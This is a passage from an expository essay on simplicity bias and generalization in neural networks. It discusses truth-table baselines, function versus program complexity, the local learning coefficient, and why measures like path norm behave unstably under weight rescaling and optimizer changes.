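Critics argue that the usual baseline, in which every function is equally likely, is far too easy to beat because it ignores how similar inputs are to one another. Most networks take inputs such as images, some of which are more alike than others, but a truth table treats them as a plain list. Under the baseline, each output is a separate coin flip. Any method that treats similar inputs similarly produces far fewer independent outputs, so its functions look simple in comparison, whether or not the method is a neural network.

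In an extreme example, a procedure that involves no learning has an enormous simplicity bias by this test. The 128 seven-bit inputs are divided into eight groups by their first three bits, and one coin flip sets the output for each group. This can produce only 256 functions, each 2¹²⁰ times as likely as under the baseline. Their truth tables consist of runs of 16 identical bits, and none has an LZ score above 63, compared with about 150 for a typical random table.

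Critics also object that a truth table allows only exact descriptions, which behave differently from approximate ones. For example, cutting a standard bell curve into slices 10⁻¹¹ wide and scattering them far apart along the number line doesn't change the entropy of the continuous distribution. But reporting a random draw to the nearest 0.1 then takes about 39 bits instead of about 5, because this now requires specifying which slice the draw came from. If a network's answers only need to be roughly right, a measure that ignores distance can miss most of what makes its function simple.

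Defenders answer that they never meant truth tables to capture everything about real inputs. They use them because estimating probabilities by counting requires a finite set of distinguishable functions, and they expect a pattern that holds for several workable measures to hold for the ideal one too. They also accept that the geometry of the inputs may contribute to the bias, but don't see why that would make the bias less real.

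This is a fair defence of the claim that the bias exists, but it leaves open whether the bias explains anything specific to neural networks. The tanh experiments by Mingard and colleagues partly answer that question. Networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 received the same inputs but had very different priors and errors on simple targets, so the input geometry can't have fixed the bias by itself. On the other hand, Zhang and Louis note that Gaussian processes closely match the performance of networks on the image datasets they study, so a method with no trained network can share whatever bias makes networks work there.

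### Functions and the programs that compute them

A function's Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how a network computes it. For example, a table of every answer for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries and takes about 87,000 bits, but a one-line program computes the same function. The function is therefore equally simple whether a network works more like the table or the program.

*Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay that describes deep learning as a search for simple programs, emphasizes the computation. It defines a program as a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which works on only a few inputs. Every network runs some program in a trivial sense, since a computer can execute it, but the essay claims that training finds a more compact "effective program" within the network, much as an engineer configures a general-purpose chip into a particular circuit.

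Its main example is a transformer that learns addition modulo 113. For each possible answer c to a + b, the trained network adds up terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for a few values of k. Every term equals 1 when c is correct. When c is one too high, the term is 0.96 for k = 5 but −0.94 for k = 50, so adding several terms can single out the right answer. Before it generalized, the network presumably used something closer to a lookup table.

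However, the early network in this example got most of the unseen sums wrong, so it computed a different function as well as running a different program. A fair test of the distinction between programs and functions would compare two networks that agree on every input.

The case for looking at programs is stronger when a network is trained further, because gradient descent depends on the current weights rather than on the shortest program for the function. Two weight settings that compute the same function can have different gradients. In *The Grokked Illusion*, two networks that were right on every test example lost different amounts of accuracy when they had to memorise new examples, a difference that the functions alone can't explain.

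The argument for measuring the complexity of the function is that test error depends only on a network's outputs. Two networks that give the same answer on every input generalize equally well, even if one is much more complicated internally. Those who favor measuring the program instead largely accept this, but they argue that the program matters for explaining how training arrives at the function.

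Their difficulty is defining the effective program. The essay acknowledges that individual neurons and weights may be the wrong units, and that a program has discrete pieces whereas weights vary continuously. In reply to the objection that most networks look messy, it compares them to a microprocessor, which runs well-organised programs that someone studying single transistors would never recognise. The comparison shows that messy networks don't refute the hypothesis. But if clean circuits support the hypothesis and messy ones are compatible with it, looking inside networks can't test it until someone specifies what a network without a program would look like.

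The local learning coefficient λ could serve as a measure of how a network implements a function. It describes how the volume of low-loss weight settings near a solution shrinks as the loss threshold falls. For example, the network f(x) = w₁w₂²x computes a target of 0 exactly at both (w₁, w₂) = (0, 1) and (1, 0). The loss is proportional to w₁²w₂⁴, so it grows as the square of the error in w₁ near the first solution and as the fourth power of the error in w₂ near the second, giving λ = 1/2 and λ = 1/4 respectively. Because the coefficient can differ between two implementations of the same function, it is useful for studying training but unsuitable as a score for the function.

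### Rescaled weights and reversed trends

Researchers often judge a measure by whether it correlates with the generalization gap. A common method is to compare pairs of networks and check whether the one with the higher score also has the larger gap. If this holds in 80 of 100 pairs and fails in 20, the correlation is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. The best-known large comparisons of measures are *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang et al., 2019) and *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020). Zhang and Louis say the lesson of these studies is that no single measure explains generalization under every change to training. They add that such comparisons often check only the direction of a change and ignore its size.

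A two-layer ReLU network with a single hidden unit, f(x) = v · ReLU(wx), shows two ways a complexity score can go wrong. The path norm in the table, a popular measure, is computed by squaring every weight, feeding the network an input of all ones, and taking the square root of the summed outputs. Researchers usually also scale it by the size of the training set.

| w | v | f(1) | Sum of squared weights | Path norm | Rise in f(1) if v rises by 0.1 |
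|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 400.09 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 904 | 60 | 0.2 |

The first two rows compute the same function for every x. In the second row, the sum of squares is about 31 times as large and the output is ten times as sensitive to a change in v, so weight norm and sharpness both give different values for the same function. The path norm is the same in both rows. In the third row, the output is ten times as large. If f is one logit of a classifier and all the other logits also grow tenfold, no predicted class changes, but the path norm rises from 6 to 60.

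Zhang and Louis show how much this can matter. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on Fashion-MNIST with increasing amounts of data. With SGD, the path norm started at around 10⁵ and fell steadily. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and neither rose nor fell steadily. When Adam's learning rate was lowered from 0.01 to 0.001, the norm started between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error barely differed between the three setups.

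Experiments with wrong labels gave equally contradictory results. As the share of wrong labels rose, the path norm fell with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 but increased at a rate of 0.1. Someone who saw only one of these experiments could wrongly generalize about how harder data affect the norm.

They also propose a score for this instability, defined as the median difference in the logarithm of the measure between pairs of runs with nearly the same test error. A score of 0.69 means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two. Path norms and several other measures had high scores. The number of parameters scored exactly 0, but only because every network in a group had the same architecture, so this perfectly stable measure could not tell those networks apart.

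Two networks with the same test error can also have learned different functions. Each might misclassify 10% of images, but different images, and one function may be simpler than the other. Most of these experiments therefore show that a measure doesn't reliably predict test error, without showing that it measures complexity incorrectly.

Another of Zhang and Louis's results avoids this weakness. In some networks with normalization layers, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant leaves the function unchanged. They prove that, for such networks, training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives exactly the same function at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and suitably adjusted weight decay. In the second version, the weights after t steps are larger by a factor of α⁻ᵗ, for a constant α just below 1. With α = 0.9999, they are about 22,000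 times as large after 100,000 steps. Any measure that differs between the two runs depends on something other than the function.

One objection is that optimizers influence which function a network learns, so a good measure should respond to them. Zhang and Louis agree, but only where the predictions change. Another objection is that researchers have already designed versions of these measures that correct for scale. Zhang and Louis reply that they tested several and still found reversed trends.

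Some researchers prefer a measure based on the probability that random weights fit the training labels, estimated with a Gaussian process. It ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty and rose smoothly with the share of wrong labels. The measure doesn't use the trained network, so it is stable under changes of optimizer but can't measure the complexity of the function a particular network learned.

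### Whether simplicity has to predict generalization

A measure of generalization has to track test error, but a measure of simplicity may not need to, because one that always favoured the more accurate network would be measuring accuracy. If two networks fit the same training data, the one that computes the simpler function should do better on new inputs when the target is simple, but it may do worse when the target is complicated. In Teney and colleagues' experiments with sums, ReLU networks failed in this way when the label switched often.

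Choosing a measure by its correlation with the generalization gap can also make the simplicity explanation circular. If researchers try 40 scores and call the one that best predicts generalization "complexity", then the claim that "networks generalize because they learn simple functions" restates how they chose the score. Prequential regret comes close to this circularity by construction, since it is nearly an average of generalization gaps.

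The explanation becomes testable if researchers choose the complexity measure in advance and apply it separately to the functions that networks prefer and to the target function. It then predicts that networks will succeed when the two complexities match and fail otherwise. Mingard and colleagues' experiments with σ_w come closest to this test because they used LZ complexity for both.

The complexity of the target is hard to measure on real data. Goldblum and colleagues show that image labels are compressible by using trained networks to compress them. This gives a valid upper limit on program length, but a network of limited size that predicts enough labels well will always compress them, so citing compressibility to explain why it predicts them well adds little. Their number sequences avoid this problem because the formulas that generate them define complexity without a network. Photographs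 have no such formula, and people know their true labelling only through examples.
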